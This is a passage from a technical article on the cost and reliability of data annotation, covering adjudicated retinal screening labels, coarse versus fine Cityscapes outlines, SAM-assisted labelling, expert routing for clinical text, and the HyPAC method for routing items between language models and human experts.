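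The remaining 0.026 came from several changes made together. The full model had more training images and a newer network design, it predicted all five grades, and the researchers chose its settings on the adjudicated tuning set. Sayres and Krause credit the tuning set with a substantial improvement, which is plausible, but the researchers did not train an otherwise identical version tuned on ordinary grades, so nobody knows how much of the 0.026 the specialists' labels contributed. The effect of image size can't be cleanly separated from the effect of the tuning set either, because the larger size was one of the settings the search chose.

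A comparison of image sizes gives better evidence that consensus labels can change a decision. For detecting mild or worse disease, larger images seemed to improve the AUC by only about one percentage point when the reference standard was the specialists' majority vote. When it was the consensus, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A team with only the majority vote might have decided that larger images didn't justify the extra computing. The gain probably looked smaller against the majority vote because nearly half of the mild cases were labeled healthy under it, so a model that correctly spotted a faint microaneurysm was often scored as wrong.

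For moderate or worse disease, though, the majority vote showed a bigger gain from larger images than the consensus did, and would have led to the same choice. Adjudication therefore seems to have mattered most for the faintest disease. It also narrowed the confidence intervals, which made it easier to tell a real improvement from chance.

The finished model had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3% for moderate or worse disease, and it agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual specialist did. These scores are now dated. The United States first cleared an automated screening system for the disease in 2018, and Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* lists three cleared systems.

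### When agreement counts as truth

Three specialists could read every image in Google's small sets, but a national screening programme produces far more images. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested Google's algorithm on 25,326 gradable photographs from Thailand. They compared it with 13 regional graders from the country's screening programme, who were ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians.

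To save time, the researchers sent only some photographs to specialists. Two retina specialists graded a photograph if the algorithm and the regional grader disagreed about its severity and at least one had rated it moderate or worse. The specialists graded it separately, then took turns revising their grades, each with access to the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a senior specialist decided. When the algorithm and the regional grader agreed, their grade became the reference standard, except for a random sample that the specialists also checked.

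Disagreement is a sensible trigger for expert review because it tends to occur where there is disease. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), three retina specialists in Poland, none with special training in screening, graded 670 eyes. They agreed unanimously on 385, nearly all of which they graded "no retinopathy". They disagreed about all but two of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. But the study treated every unanimous grade as final, so these figures can't show how often unanimous graders were wrong.

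Suppose a programme has 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show disease that needs referral. The grader finds 700 of these and the algorithm finds 900. To keep the example simple, neither raises any false alarms. Their results on the 1,000 diseased photographs overlap like this:

| | Algorithm finds it | Algorithm misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader finds it | 680 | 20 |
| Grader misses it | 220 | 80 |

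The specialists review the 240 diseased photographs on which the grader and the algorithm disagree, and grade them all correctly. With the 680 that both found, these bring the reference standard's total to 920 diseased photographs. The other 80 count as healthy because the grader and the algorithm both graded them healthy. The algorithm's sensitivity therefore appears to be 900/920, or 98%, instead of the true 90%, and the grader's appears to be 76% instead of 70%.

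More work on the disagreements would not uncover the 80 missed cases, because the human and the algorithm agree on them. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about 30 of the same cases. But an algorithm trained on human grades is likely to repeat some human mistakes, and a faint microaneurysm is harder for both to detect than a large haemorrhage. Shared false alarms also go undetected, which makes specificity look too high.

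The specialists can correct this by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example, both called 9,080 photographs healthy. If the specialists check one in ten of these, they can expect to find about 8 of the missed cases, and each counts as ten, by the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects other uneven samples. Chance might give them 5 or 11 instead, which would put the algorithm's estimated sensitivity at 93% or 87%, both closer to the truth than 98%.

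Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues did this with 5% of their agreements, 1,250 photographs in all. The specialists upheld the shared verdict on whether the disease was moderate or worse about 96% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but extending the remaining 4% to all the unchecked agreements changed the results considerably:

| Moderate or worse disease | Sensitivity as first measured | Sensitivity after the audit | Specificity as first measured | Specificity after the audit |
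|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional graders | 73% | 61% | 98% | 96% |
| Algorithm | 97% | 86% | 96% | 93% |

The algorithm still found many more cases than the graders did. Shared misses add the same number of cases to both denominators, so they distort the comparison less than the individual scores. A health ministry needs the individual scores to estimate how many patients the system will miss, and here the estimated miss rate rose from 3% to 14%. Part of that rise may have occurred because the specialists tended to choose the more severe grade in ambiguous cases.

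The audit is harder to interpret for macular oedema. It lowered the algorithm's sensitivity from 95% to 88%, but the paper gives the specialists' agreement with the shared label as 87.5% in one place and 99.1% in another. The results section of the preprint, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), included only the uncorrected scores, and the published paper's abstract still gives them first.

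### Random checks and current practice

A random check can continue after a system goes into use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how about 400 images were drawn at random each quarter from all uses of Google's screening system. Three American ophthalmologists graded and adjudicated each image, whether or not anyone had questioned the algorithm's result, so they could catch errors that the algorithm shared with local staff.

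The 4,537 images collected from the largest user, Aravind Eye Hospitals, between 2019 and 2023 included 146 that showed severe or proliferative disease. The algorithm graded four of the 146 too low, though still high enough for a referral. These results leave out images on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, which were probably among the hardest. Random checking also requires many expert readings when disease is rare. It took more than 13,000 to test the algorithm on 146 advanced cases.

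Many studies still send only disagreements to a senior expert. In England, *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (2011) sent disagreements between routine graders and software to arbitration. In Egypt, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes* (2023) used three graders for each photograph and called in a consultant only when they differed.

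*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, September 2026) has much the same design. The study tested a smartphone-based camera with built-in AI on outpatients at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Two optometrists graded the photographs independently, without seeing the AI's results. A senior retina specialist settled their disagreements and reviewed the cases of retinopathy they had identified, but not the patients both had cleared.

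Here the AI's output did not affect which patients the specialist reviewed, and this changes the effect of a shared error. If both optometrists missed a case that the AI caught, the AI's correct answer would count as a false alarm. The AI had four false alarms, and the specialist would not have reviewed any of those patients whom both optometrists had cleared. If all three missed a case, the error would not appear in the results.

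Only 11 of the 1,198 patients with usable photographs had disease that needed referral, and the AI found 10 of them, a sensitivity of 91%. One more case, missed by both the AI and the graders, would lower that to 83%. Full eye examinations with dilated pupils, which 218 patients went on to have, provided a partial check. They found ten cases. The graders had already identified nine, and the tenth patient's photographs had been unusable. But these patients were not a random sample, and they were fewer than a third of the 739 whom the study had referred.

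A 5% audit like the Thai one would have added about 60 patients to the specialist's work and probably found no missed cases. Even then, dozens of the 1,187 patients counted as free of referable disease could still have had it. In a study this small, having the specialist check all of them would have been better, and at a minute each would have taken about 20 hours.

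## Street scenes: seven-minute outlines and ninety-minute outlines

The expensive retinal grades came from better-qualified doctors. For street photographs, a label can also cost more because someone has drawn it in more detail. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of images from a car-mounted camera in 50 cities, most of them German. The images are for training and testing systems that do semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel a class, such as road, car or person. Self-driving cars are one use for it.

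| | Fine labels | Coarse labels |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000, from 27 cities | 20,000, from the other 23 cities |
| How the team chose them | by hand, for variety | one every 20 seconds or 20 metres of driving |
| Time per image | over 90 minutes, including quality control | under 7 minutes |
| Total time | about 7,500 hours | about 2,300 hours |
| Pixels with a label | 97.1% | 67.5% |
| Use | training, tuning and testing | training only |

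The fine images were a fifth of the total but took about three quarters of the annotation time. Their share may be higher, because Cordts and colleagues also give a total of 1,300 hours for the coarse set, or about 4 minutes an image. That total would raise the fine images' share to 85%.

Only 2,975 of the fine images are for training. The other 2,025 are for tuning and testing, so about 3,000 hours of the most careful annotation went into evaluating models.

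### What the coarse labels leave out

For a fine label, annotators outlined everything in the picture from back to front, so they drew each shared boundary only once. For a coarse label, they labelled as much of the picture as they could in the time allowed, and the only rule was that each polygon had to contain pixels of a single class.

The quickest way to follow the rule is to stay well inside each object. Suppose an annotator leaves a 5-pixel margin on every side. A pedestrian who fills a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 100 tall gets labels on 30 × 90 = 2,700 of 4,000 pixels, or 68%. A more distant pedestrian, 12 pixels by 30, gets labels on 40 of 360 pixels, or 11%, and a pole 8 pixels wide gets none.

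The labels inside the polygons are still nearly all correct. Cordts and colleagues had the 5,000 fine images labelled coarsely as well, and 97% of the pixels with a coarse label had the same class in the fine version. That is close to the limit, since two people who finely labelled the same 30 images agreed on 96% of pixels (98% excluding those that either had marked as unclear). But the 97% excludes pixels with no coarse label, which make up about a third of the picture and are mostly along edges and on small or distant objects.

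The usual score for segmentation does count missed pixels. It is called intersection over union, and for each class it is:

correct pixels / (correct pixels + wrongly included pixels + missed pixels)

If a model marks 100 pixels as bicycle, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20 bicycle pixels, it scores 80/120, or 67%. The overall score is the average over 19 classes, so thin poles count as much as the road.

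When Cordts and colleagues trained the same type of network on each kind of label, the coarse labels alone were a poor use of annotation time. The network scored 58.3 with 500 fine images, which took 750 hours to label, and 58.0 with all 20,000 coarse images, which took 1,300 hours. With 3,475 fine images it scored 65.3. On a version of the score that gives small objects more weight, the coarse labels did clearly worse than the 500 fine ones, at 31.8 against 37.4.

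### Getting the edges from somewhere else

In *Urban Scene Semantic Segmentation with Low-Cost Coarse Annotation*, Das, Xian and colleagues (2022) made the same coarse labels much more useful by adding computer-generated street scenes. The software that draws these scenes also records the class of every pixel, so their exact edges need no annotation.

Das and colleagues first trained a model on coarsely labeled images and generated images together, with an extra penalty for misplaced edges in the generated ones. They also pasted generated objects into real photographs. The model then predicted classes for the unlabeled pixels in the coarsely labeled images. They kept a prediction only if the model gave the same class for six versions of the image (three sizes, each with and without mirroring) and its average confidence was above 90%. They then retrained the model on the fuller labels and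 repeated the process.

Nobody drew new outlines for the Cityscapes experiments. Das and colleagues used existing labels and charged 90 minutes for each fine one and 7 for each coarse one:

| Training data | Labelling hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fine images | 75 | 37.2 |
| 500 coarse images, plus generated scenes | 58 | 67.5 |
| 2,975 fine images | 4,462 | 77.4 |
| 8,000 coarse images, plus generated scenes | 933 | 77.5 |
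| All coarse images, then all fine ones | 6,795 | 79.3 |
| The same, plus generated scenes in the first stage | 6,795 | 81.8 |

The model trained on 933 hours of annotation matched the one trained on 4,462 hours overall. It was better on some rarer classes, such as trains and riders, and worse on pavements and open ground.

The 30-point gap at the smallest budget is misleadingly large because the model with 50 fine images had no other data to learn from. Das and colleagues also tested a method that combines the 50 fine images with unlabelled photographs, and it scored 62.0, which reduces the gap to 5.5 points. With budgets of 233 and 300 hours, the gap was only 1.4 points. The budgets also leave out the 500 fine images used for scoring, which took another 750 hours. Including those hours, the smaller plan takes about a third as long as the full one, rather than a fifth.

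They repeated the work on BDD100k, another set of driving images, and scored 58.5 with 466 hours of annotation, compared with 58.8 with 3,750 hours. This is weaker evidence because BDD100k has no coarse labels, so they had to simulate them from fine ones.

Their choice of images helped too. They trained a first model on 1,000 random coarse images, used it to guess which classes appeared in the rest, and picked further images so that rare classes were well represented. With 8,000 images, this method scored 68.4 and random selection scored 66.5.

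Adding coarse labels to fine ones can also make a model worse. Some and Namboodiri (2025), in *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?*, trained a model on all 20,000 coarse images and the 2,975 fine ones at once, and it did much worse than with the fine ones alone. Das and colleagues gained about two points by training on the coarse images first and the fine ones afterwards. One of the early systems that Cordts and colleagues report rose from 63.1 to 64.8 when trained on batches of five fine and five coarse images. The three networks differed, but the results suggest that a large coarse set should not outweigh the fine one during training.

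### Finding the split while spending the budget

A team with a new kind of image has no such results to go by. Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023), in *Full or Weak annotations?*, propose a way to find a good split during the project. Their cheap label is shallower than a coarse outline. It lists the classes that appear in an image, without saying where they are. With C of these lists and S full outlines, at costs α_c and α_s, the aim is to get the best expected score u(C,S) while keeping α_c C + α_s S within the budget. The method works in rounds:

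1. Buy a first batch of both kinds of label. For Cityscapes, this was 8% of the labels available of each kind.
2. Draw M mixtures of different sizes from the labels bought so far, such as 50 outlines with 200 class lists. Train a model on each mixture and score it.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This is a statistical model that estimates the score for every possible mixture and how uncertain each estimate is. The uncertainty is smallest near mixtures already tried.
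4. Use the estimates to calculate how much each affordable mixture can be expected to improve on the best score so far.
5. Buy the cheapest addition that offers a set share of the largest expected improvement the full budget could bring. With eight rounds, the share is one eighth in the first round, one seventh in the second, and all of it in the last.
6. Return to step 2 with the larger set of labels.

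The Gaussian process starts from the assumption that scores rise with the logarithm of the number of labels:

μ(C,S) = γ_c log(β_c C + 1) + γ_s log(β_s S + 1)

Here μ is the expected score before the process adjusts to the measured results, and the γs and βs are fitted to those results. Under this formula, each additional label of the same kind adds less than the one before.

The expected improvement in step 4 is the average of max(u − m*, 0), where m* is the best score so far. Suppose m* is 70. A mixture that is certain to score 71 has an expected improvement of 1. A mixture that is equally likely to score 66 or 75 has a lower average score, 70.5, but its expected improvement is 2.5, because a score below 70 counts as zero improvement. The method therefore tends to select uncertain mixtures that might score very high.

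Gamazo Tejero and colleagues tested it on four datasets, revealing existing labels as the method "bought" them. They assumed that an outline costs 12 times as much as a class list. The table compares the method with three of the ten fixed splits they tried. Each figure is an average score, as a percentage of the score with full supervision:

| Dataset | 95% of budget on outlines | 70% | 50% | Adaptive method |
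|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 73.9 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Retinal scans | 95.4 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 92.6 |
| Underwater photographs | 72.1 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 81.9 |
| Everyday photographs | 44.3 | 46.0 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Average | 71.4 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 73.5 |

On average, the method beat the best fixed split by only half a point, and on the retinal scans it was nearly three points behind the best. Its main use is to protect a team from guessing a bad split. Spending 95% of the budget on outlines was best for Cityscapes and the retinal scans, but it lost about ten points on the underwater photographs.

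Choosing the best split from a small first batch and keeping to it worked well with small budgets but became less competitive as the budget grew. The adaptive method's results on the underwater photographs got worse once the budget passed the equivalent of about 3,500 class lists, because scores on that dataset stopped following the logarithmic curve.

The method also needs a lot of extra training. Eight rounds with M models each take 8 × M training runs, compared with one for a fixed split. If M is 10 and a run costs $10 in computing, the 80 runs cost $800. At $20 an hour, that would pay for 40 hours of annotation, or about 27 fine Cityscapes images. The cost is minor for a project with a budget of thousands of annotation hours, but a small project might do better to spend the money on labels.

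Gamazo Tejero and colleagues avoided most of this training in their test by training models on 121 mixtures per dataset and interpolating the scores of all other mixtures. Real training runs would give noisier scores, which could result in a worse split. The researchers also started every model from random weights to maximize the effect of the class lists. Most teams start from a model already trained on millions of photographs, so the lists would probably add less for them.

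The cost ratio is also uncertain. Class lists cost roughly a hundredth as much as outlines in the paper's introduction, but a twelfth as much in its main experiments. On Cityscapes, the method did better than the average fixed split at ratios from 5 to 50, so it doesn't seem to need an exact estimate.

### What automatic outlining does to the price

Since 2023, annotators have been able to use Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) to outline an object by clicking on it or drawing a box around it. According to *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025), a box takes 12 to 15 seconds to draw, while an outline takes over two minutes by hand. The dataset's annotators drew only boxes, and SAM turned them into outlines in about half a second per image.

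The time saved varies widely by task. In *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), a geoscientist outlined avalanches on the same 25 radar images by hand and with a SAM-based tool, and the tool cut the median time by about 60%. *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) reports an average saving of 78% when annotators corrected a model's outlines of steel structures instead of starting from nothing. Even on the hardest type of image, where the model's outlines overlapped the final ones by only 32%, correcting them saved 73% of the time. But four neurosurgeons who outlined three brain tumours with the tool in *Interactive Medical-SAM2 GUI* (2026) saved only 10%, which was not statistically significant with so few cases.

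In *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026), 30 crowd workers were faster and more accurate when they used ready-made SAM outlines than when they drew polygons.

Some of the timings are hard to compare. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reviews a study in which a physician outlined hearts on CT scans in 122 seconds with a model's help and 421 seconds by hand. Those times exclude pauses of 20 seconds or more, when the physician may have been thinking.

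Nobody in these studies timed a full Cityscapes image, but applying their savings to the 90 minutes gives an idea of what could change:

| Time saved on a fine image | Minutes per fine image | Cost compared with a coarse image | Fine images for the price of 20,000 coarse ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12.9 times | 1,556 |
| 10%, as with the brain tumours | 81 | 11.6 times | 1,728 |
| 60%, as with the avalanches | 36 | 5.1 times | 3,889 |
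| 78%, as with the steel | 20 | 2.8 times | 7,071 |

The last row is probably too optimistic for streets. Part of the 90 minutes is quality control, which a drawing tool may not shorten. Some and Namboodiri also found that SAM worked well on cars, people and traffic signs but poorly on buildings, sky and vegetation. But even with a 60% saving, the hours spent on the coarse set would have been enough to produce more fine training images than Cityscapes has.

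Some and Namboodiri advise teams to ignore coarse labels. When they used SAM to sharpen the coarse outlines, one of their two models improved by up to three points and the other hardly changed. They had more success with SAM 2, which tracks objects through video. Each fine image in Cityscapes is one frame of a 1.8-second clip, so they used SAM 2 to carry the image's outlines to an earlier and a later frame. A model trained on about 990 hand-labelled frames and twice as many automatically labelled ones scored 74.5, compared with 75.7 for one trained on 2,975 hand-labelled frames. Hand-labelling the smaller set would have taken about 1,500 hours, compared with 4,462 for the larger one.

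When the researchers kept the training set the same size but took eleven frames from each clip, the score fell to about 64. The automatic outlines were not the main problem, since a model trained only on them, with two frames from each of 1,488 clips, scored 74.8. Frames within a clip are nearly identical, so taking more from each clip meant covering fewer streets. A team with such a tool should therefore spend the hours it saves on outlining new places.

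Models can also take over some of the checking. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta labelled images for a newer version of the tool, which finds every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". A model drew the outlines, and people at first judged whether each was good enough and whether any objects were missing. Meta then trained language models on those judgements to do the same checks, and people concentrated on correcting the outlines that failed. This more than doubled output compared with using only human checkers. In a project like this, the shallow label is a yes or no on an existing outline, and the deep label is a correction by hand.

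## Text labelling: predicting which items need an expert

Meta's project had to check every outline to find the ones that needed correcting by hand. With text, the wording alone can suggest which items a cheap labeller will get wrong, so a team can send those to an expert from the start. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) tried this on the abstracts of clinical trial papers.

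Labellers highlighted the phrases that described a trial's patients, treatments and outcomes. Crowd workers had already labelled 4,741 abstracts, and medical experts had labelled another 191, which the researchers used for testing. The crowd found it easy to label a sentence saying that a study had 80 patients but hard to label one about "RA patients", probably because few people outside medicine know that RA means rheumatoid arthritis.

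### Predicting difficulty from the text

Yang and colleagues defined a sentence's difficulty by how closely the crowd's highlighting matched the experts'. They counted how many people in each group had highlighted each word and calculated the correlation between the two sets of counts. A lower correlation meant a harder sentence. A sentence counted as maximally easy if nobody highlighted anything, and as maximally hard if only one of the groups did.

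This definition needs expert labels, which the 4,741 training abstracts didn't have, so the researchers used a model's predictions instead. They split the abstracts into ten parts, trained the model on the crowd's labels for nine and had it label the tenth, then repeated this for each part. A sentence counted as hard if the crowd's labels differed from the model's. On the test abstracts, which did have expert labels, difficulty scores based on the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.71 with scores based on the expert labels, depending on the type of phrase.

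They then trained another model to predict the difficulty score from the sentence alone. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.55 to 0.62, so they were useful but rough. Agreement among the crowd workers predicted difficulty poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.3. Workers who don't recognise a drug's name may all leave it out and so agree on a wrong label.

### What the experts added

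To test whether difficulty was a good way to choose items, the researchers hired five people with advanced medical training through Upwork, a site for freelancers. The experts relabelled the treatments in the 1,000 abstracts with the most hard sentences and in 1,000 chosen at random. About 250 abstracts were in both sets. The work cost $3,000, or about $1.50 for each abstract read by one expert.

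The researchers then trained the same type of model on different mixtures of labels. Precision is the share of the model's highlights that were right, recall is the share of the correct phrases that it found, and F1 combines the two into one score:

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, 1,000 hardest abstracts | 83.7 | 44.6 | 58.5 |
| Crowd, 1,000 random abstracts | 78.6 | 49.2 | 60.5 |
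| Crowd, all abstracts | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| Experts, 1,000 hardest | 68.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Experts, 1,000 random | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| Experts on 1,000 random, crowd on the rest | 85.1 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Experts on 1,000 hardest, crowd on the rest | 83.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| Experts on both sets, crowd on the rest | 82.2 | 61.9 | 70.6 |

Models trained on a thousand expert-labelled abstracts did better than models trained on nearly five times as many crowd-labelled ones. Crowd workers' main error was missing phrases, so models trained on their labels had low recall. The paper reports an F1 of 69.6 for training on all of the expert-labelled abstracts (about 1,750) and no crowd labels, but the precision and recall it lists give an F1 of 68.1. Training on the mixed set, in which experts labelled the hardest abstracts, gave a higher F1 than either figure.

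Choosing hard abstracts for the experts helped when the training set mixed crowd and expert labels, because the experts replaced the crowd's worst labels, but it didn't help when the model learned only from expert labels. Replacing crowd labels with expert ones on the hardest abstracts raised F1 by 8.3 points, compared with 6.5 for random abstracts. Relabelling the 600 hardest abstracts was about as useful as relabelling 1,000 random ones.

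Yang and colleagues also used the difficulty scores in a way that required no extra payment. They gave the hardest fifth of the crowd's sentences less weight in training, down to half the normal weight for the very hardest. This raised F1 from 65.3 to 68.8. The experts' work on the 1,000 hardest abstracts, which cost about $1,500, added only 1.6 points more than this free adjustment. The researchers don't report trying both together.

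The experts did this work live, but the routing was partly simulated because the crowd had already labelled every abstract. In a real project, the hard abstracts could go straight to the experts, which would also save the cost of crowd labels for them.

*CROWD-IN-THE-LOOP* (Wang, Akbik and colleagues, 2017) trained a similar router for semantic role labelling (marking who did what to whom in a sentence). The router cut the experts' workload by over two thirds with little loss in quality.

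A router can also predict the mistakes of a model instead of a crowd. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) multiplies two scores for each item, one for how much the model would learn from an expert's label and one for how likely the model is to get the item wrong. The second score matters because the model will label whatever the expert doesn't. In simulations with existing labels, the method beat the best earlier one by an average of 0.5% for film reviews and by 4.5% to 4.9% for two harder tasks.

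### Learning where two labellers differ

*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) develops a theory of this kind of routing. In its example, either an expensive physician or a cheaper resident (a doctor in training) can label a set of medical images. The aim is to train a classifier that agrees with the physician, using as few of the physician's labels as possible.

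A second classifier, called the difference classifier, predicts where the resident's label would differ from the physician's. The procedure goes in rounds:

1. Keep track of all the classifiers that still fit the labels reasonably well. If they all give an image the same label, accept it without asking anyone.
2. Take a random sample of the images on which they differ, and have both doctors label it. Train the difference classifier on the results.
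3. For further images of this contested kind, ask the physician if the difference classifier predicts a difference. Otherwise, ask the resident.
4. Retrain on all the labels, halve the target error and start again with a smaller contested region.

Step 2 uses only contested images because nobody needs to label the others. If a tenth of the images are contested, training the difference classifier takes roughly a tenth of the physician labels it would otherwise need.

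Missing a difference is a much worse mistake for the difference classifier than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary physician label, while a missed difference puts a wrong label into the training set. The missed images probably have something in common, since the same classifier overlooked them all. So the main classifier learns the resident's mistake, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct it.

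Suppose the resident would mislabel 1,000 of 10,000 images. One difference classifier catches 900 of these and raises 600 false alarms. Another catches 990 and raises 2,000. The first makes 700 mistakes and the second makes 2,010, so ordinary training would favour the first. But the first leaves 100 wrong labels in the data, while the second leaves 10 and requires 1,490 more physician labels.

Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore set a strict limit on missed differences and, within that limit, send as few images to the physician as they can. If h(x) = +1 means that the classifier predicts a difference for image x, the training problem is:

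minimise the number of images with h(x) = +1,
while keeping the share with h(x) = −1 and y_O ≠ y_W below the limit

Here y_O is the physician's label and y_W is the resident's. The limit gets tighter as the target error falls.

### When the saving disappears

Leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary active learning with the physician alone needs this many labels:

θd(1 + ν²/ε²)

Here ν is the error of the best possible classifier of the chosen type, ε is the additional error that the team will accept, and d measures how complex the classifiers are. θ measures how slowly the contested region shrinks as the classifier improves. With the resident's help, the number becomes:

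θ′d(1 + ν²/ε²) + θd′(1 + ν/ε)

θ′ is smaller than θ if the difference classifier can leave many contested images to the resident. The second term is the cost of training the difference classifier, whose complexity is d′. If ν is 10% and ε is 1%, the first bracket is 101 and the second is 11, so the additional cost is fairly small. If a perfect classifier exists, ν is 0 and both brackets are 1. Training the difference classifier can then cost as much as it saves, unless it is much simpler than the main one.

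The resident also stops reducing the number of physician labels needed if the resident is mostly wrong near the decision boundary, where a small change in the image would change the correct label. Early rounds still need fewer physician labels because the resident can handle the clear cases, but in later rounds only borderline images are still contested, so nearly all go to the physician. This is probably common, since borderline images are hard for residents too. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest that such a team should eventually stop using the resident.

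Random mistakes are also a problem, because no classifier can predict when the resident will click the wrong button. The only way to avoid missed differences is then to send almost everything to the physician. For mistakes like these, it would make more sense to ask several residents and take a vote.

The theory is a guide to what matters, but the published algorithm requires too many labels to be followed literally. Its formula for the size of the training sample in step 2 begins with the constant 65,536. With a simple difference classifier (d′ = 10), a tenth of images contested, a target error of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 19 million physician labels. Constants this large come from making the proof work. A practical version would need far fewer labels but wouldn't have the same guarantee.

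### HyPAC: two models, one person and two thresholds

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method with a guarantee that a team could use in practice. It routes each item to a fast language model, a slower one that reasons at length before answering, or a human expert. The team chooses a maximum error rate, ε, and the method searches for the cheapest routing that keeps errors below it.

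Every item gets an uncertainty score U(x) between 0 and 1. The main version is 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its answer, so a model that was sure of every word scores close to 0. Two thresholds, u₁ and u₂, then decide who labels the item:

| Uncertainty | Labeller |
|---|---|
| U(x) ≤ u₁ | fast model |
| u₁ < U(x) ≤ u₂ | slow model |
| U(x) > u₂ | human expert |

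Raising either threshold saves money and normally adds errors. To set them, the team goes through these steps:

1. Draw m random items for calibration and run both models on all of them.
2. Ask the expert to label each item with probability p.
3. For every pair of thresholds on a grid, work out which label each calibration item would have received and estimate the error rate.
4. Add a safety margin to each estimate.
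5. Choose the cheapest pair whose estimate plus margin is no more than ε.

The estimate in step 3 is:

R̂(u₁,u₂) = (1/m) × Σ (Z_i/p_i) × ℓ_i

Z_i is 1 if the expert labelled item i and 0 if not, p_i is the probability of asking the expert to label item i, and ℓ_i is 1 if the routed label is wrong and 0 if right. Dividing by p_i is inverse-probability weighting again. Zeng and colleagues call it importance sampling, but in practice they use the same probability, 0.9, for every item.

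Step 4 turns the estimate into an upper confidence bound:

L̂ = R̂ + z × σ̂/√m

σ̂ is the standard deviation of the weighted errors, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose there are 300 calibration items, the expert labels 270 of them, and a certain pair of thresholds would have given 8 of those the wrong label. The estimated error rate is 8/270, or 3.0%, and the margin is 1.7 points, so the bound is 4.7% and the pair passes a limit of 5%. With 9 errors the bound is 5.1% and the pair fails.

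The margin is needed because the cheapest pair that looks acceptable on the calibration items often does so only by chance. Zeng and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that compares the plain estimate with the limit, and its error rate went above 5%.

### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee is:

P(R(û₁,û₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

R is the true error rate on new items, û₁ and û₂ are the chosen thresholds, and α is the accepted risk of failure. If a team repeated the whole calibration many times with ε and α both at 0.05, at least 95% of the runs would produce thresholds with a true error rate of 5% or less. Statisticians call this a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee.

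It holds only if the calibration items come from the same source as the items to be labelled and the models do not change afterwards. The expert's labels count as correct, so the error rate measures disagreement with the expert. The margin must also be wide enough. The formula above relies on an approximation that holds for large samples, and in some of the researchers' own tests, more than 5% of runs exceeded the error limit. They offer stricter margins that are valid for small samples but save less money.

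The proof of the guarantee assumes that the slow model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, not only on average, although Zeng and colleagues say that the guarantee needs no assumptions about the quality of the models. A slow model would violate this assumption if it sometimes reasoned its way from a right answer to a wrong one on easy items.

Having two thresholds may also weaken the proof. A team can order the settings of a single threshold from safe to risky, because lowering it always makes the labels safer. There is no such order for two thresholds, since raising one while lowering the other can either raise or reduce the error rate. A bad pair then has more chances to pass by luck, and the proof doesn't seem to account fully for this.

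### Where the 78.51% comes from

The paper's summary says that HyPAC cut annotation costs by 78.51%. This is the result for one test, MATH-500, which consists of 500 mathematics problems. The full results, averaged over 100 random splits of the data and with a limit of 5%, vary a good deal:

| Task | Fast model correct | Slow model correct | Errors after routing | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
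| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 79.8% | 81.6% | 4.1% | 49.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 91.8% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 78.5% |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-L5) | 91.1% | 94.7% | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra-Logic) | 79.1% | 89.0% | 4.5% | 46.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 92.7% | 97.6% | 3.3% | 86.5% |

HyPAC saves the most where the models are already accurate. On MATH-500, the slow model is wrong on only 4% of problems, so it could have labelled everything without a person and kept the error rate below 5%. The general knowledge questions and logic puzzles are a better test, and on those HyPAC saved about half the cost. With a weaker pair of models, which solved 13% and 35% of the logic puzzles, HyPAC cost 20% more than using experts for everything.

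The "human" labels were the benchmarks' own answers, which the researchers revealed whenever the method required one, so no experts took part. They priced a human label at 32,768 tokens, the maximum length of a model's answer. At $0.25 per million tokens, the price that Donhauser and colleagues assumed for a model on their own hardware, an expert's solution to a mathematics problem would cost less than one cent. At a realistic price for human labels, the cost of the models' tokens would hardly matter, and the saving would depend almost entirely on how many items still went to a person.

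The percentage also leaves out calibration. For MATH-500, the researchers used 300 problems to set the thresholds, with human labels for about 270 of them, and calculated the saving only on the other 200. Over all 500 problems, the saving would be about 36%, before counting the cost of running both models on the calibration set. In a larger project of 10,000 problems with the same calibration, it would be about 76%.

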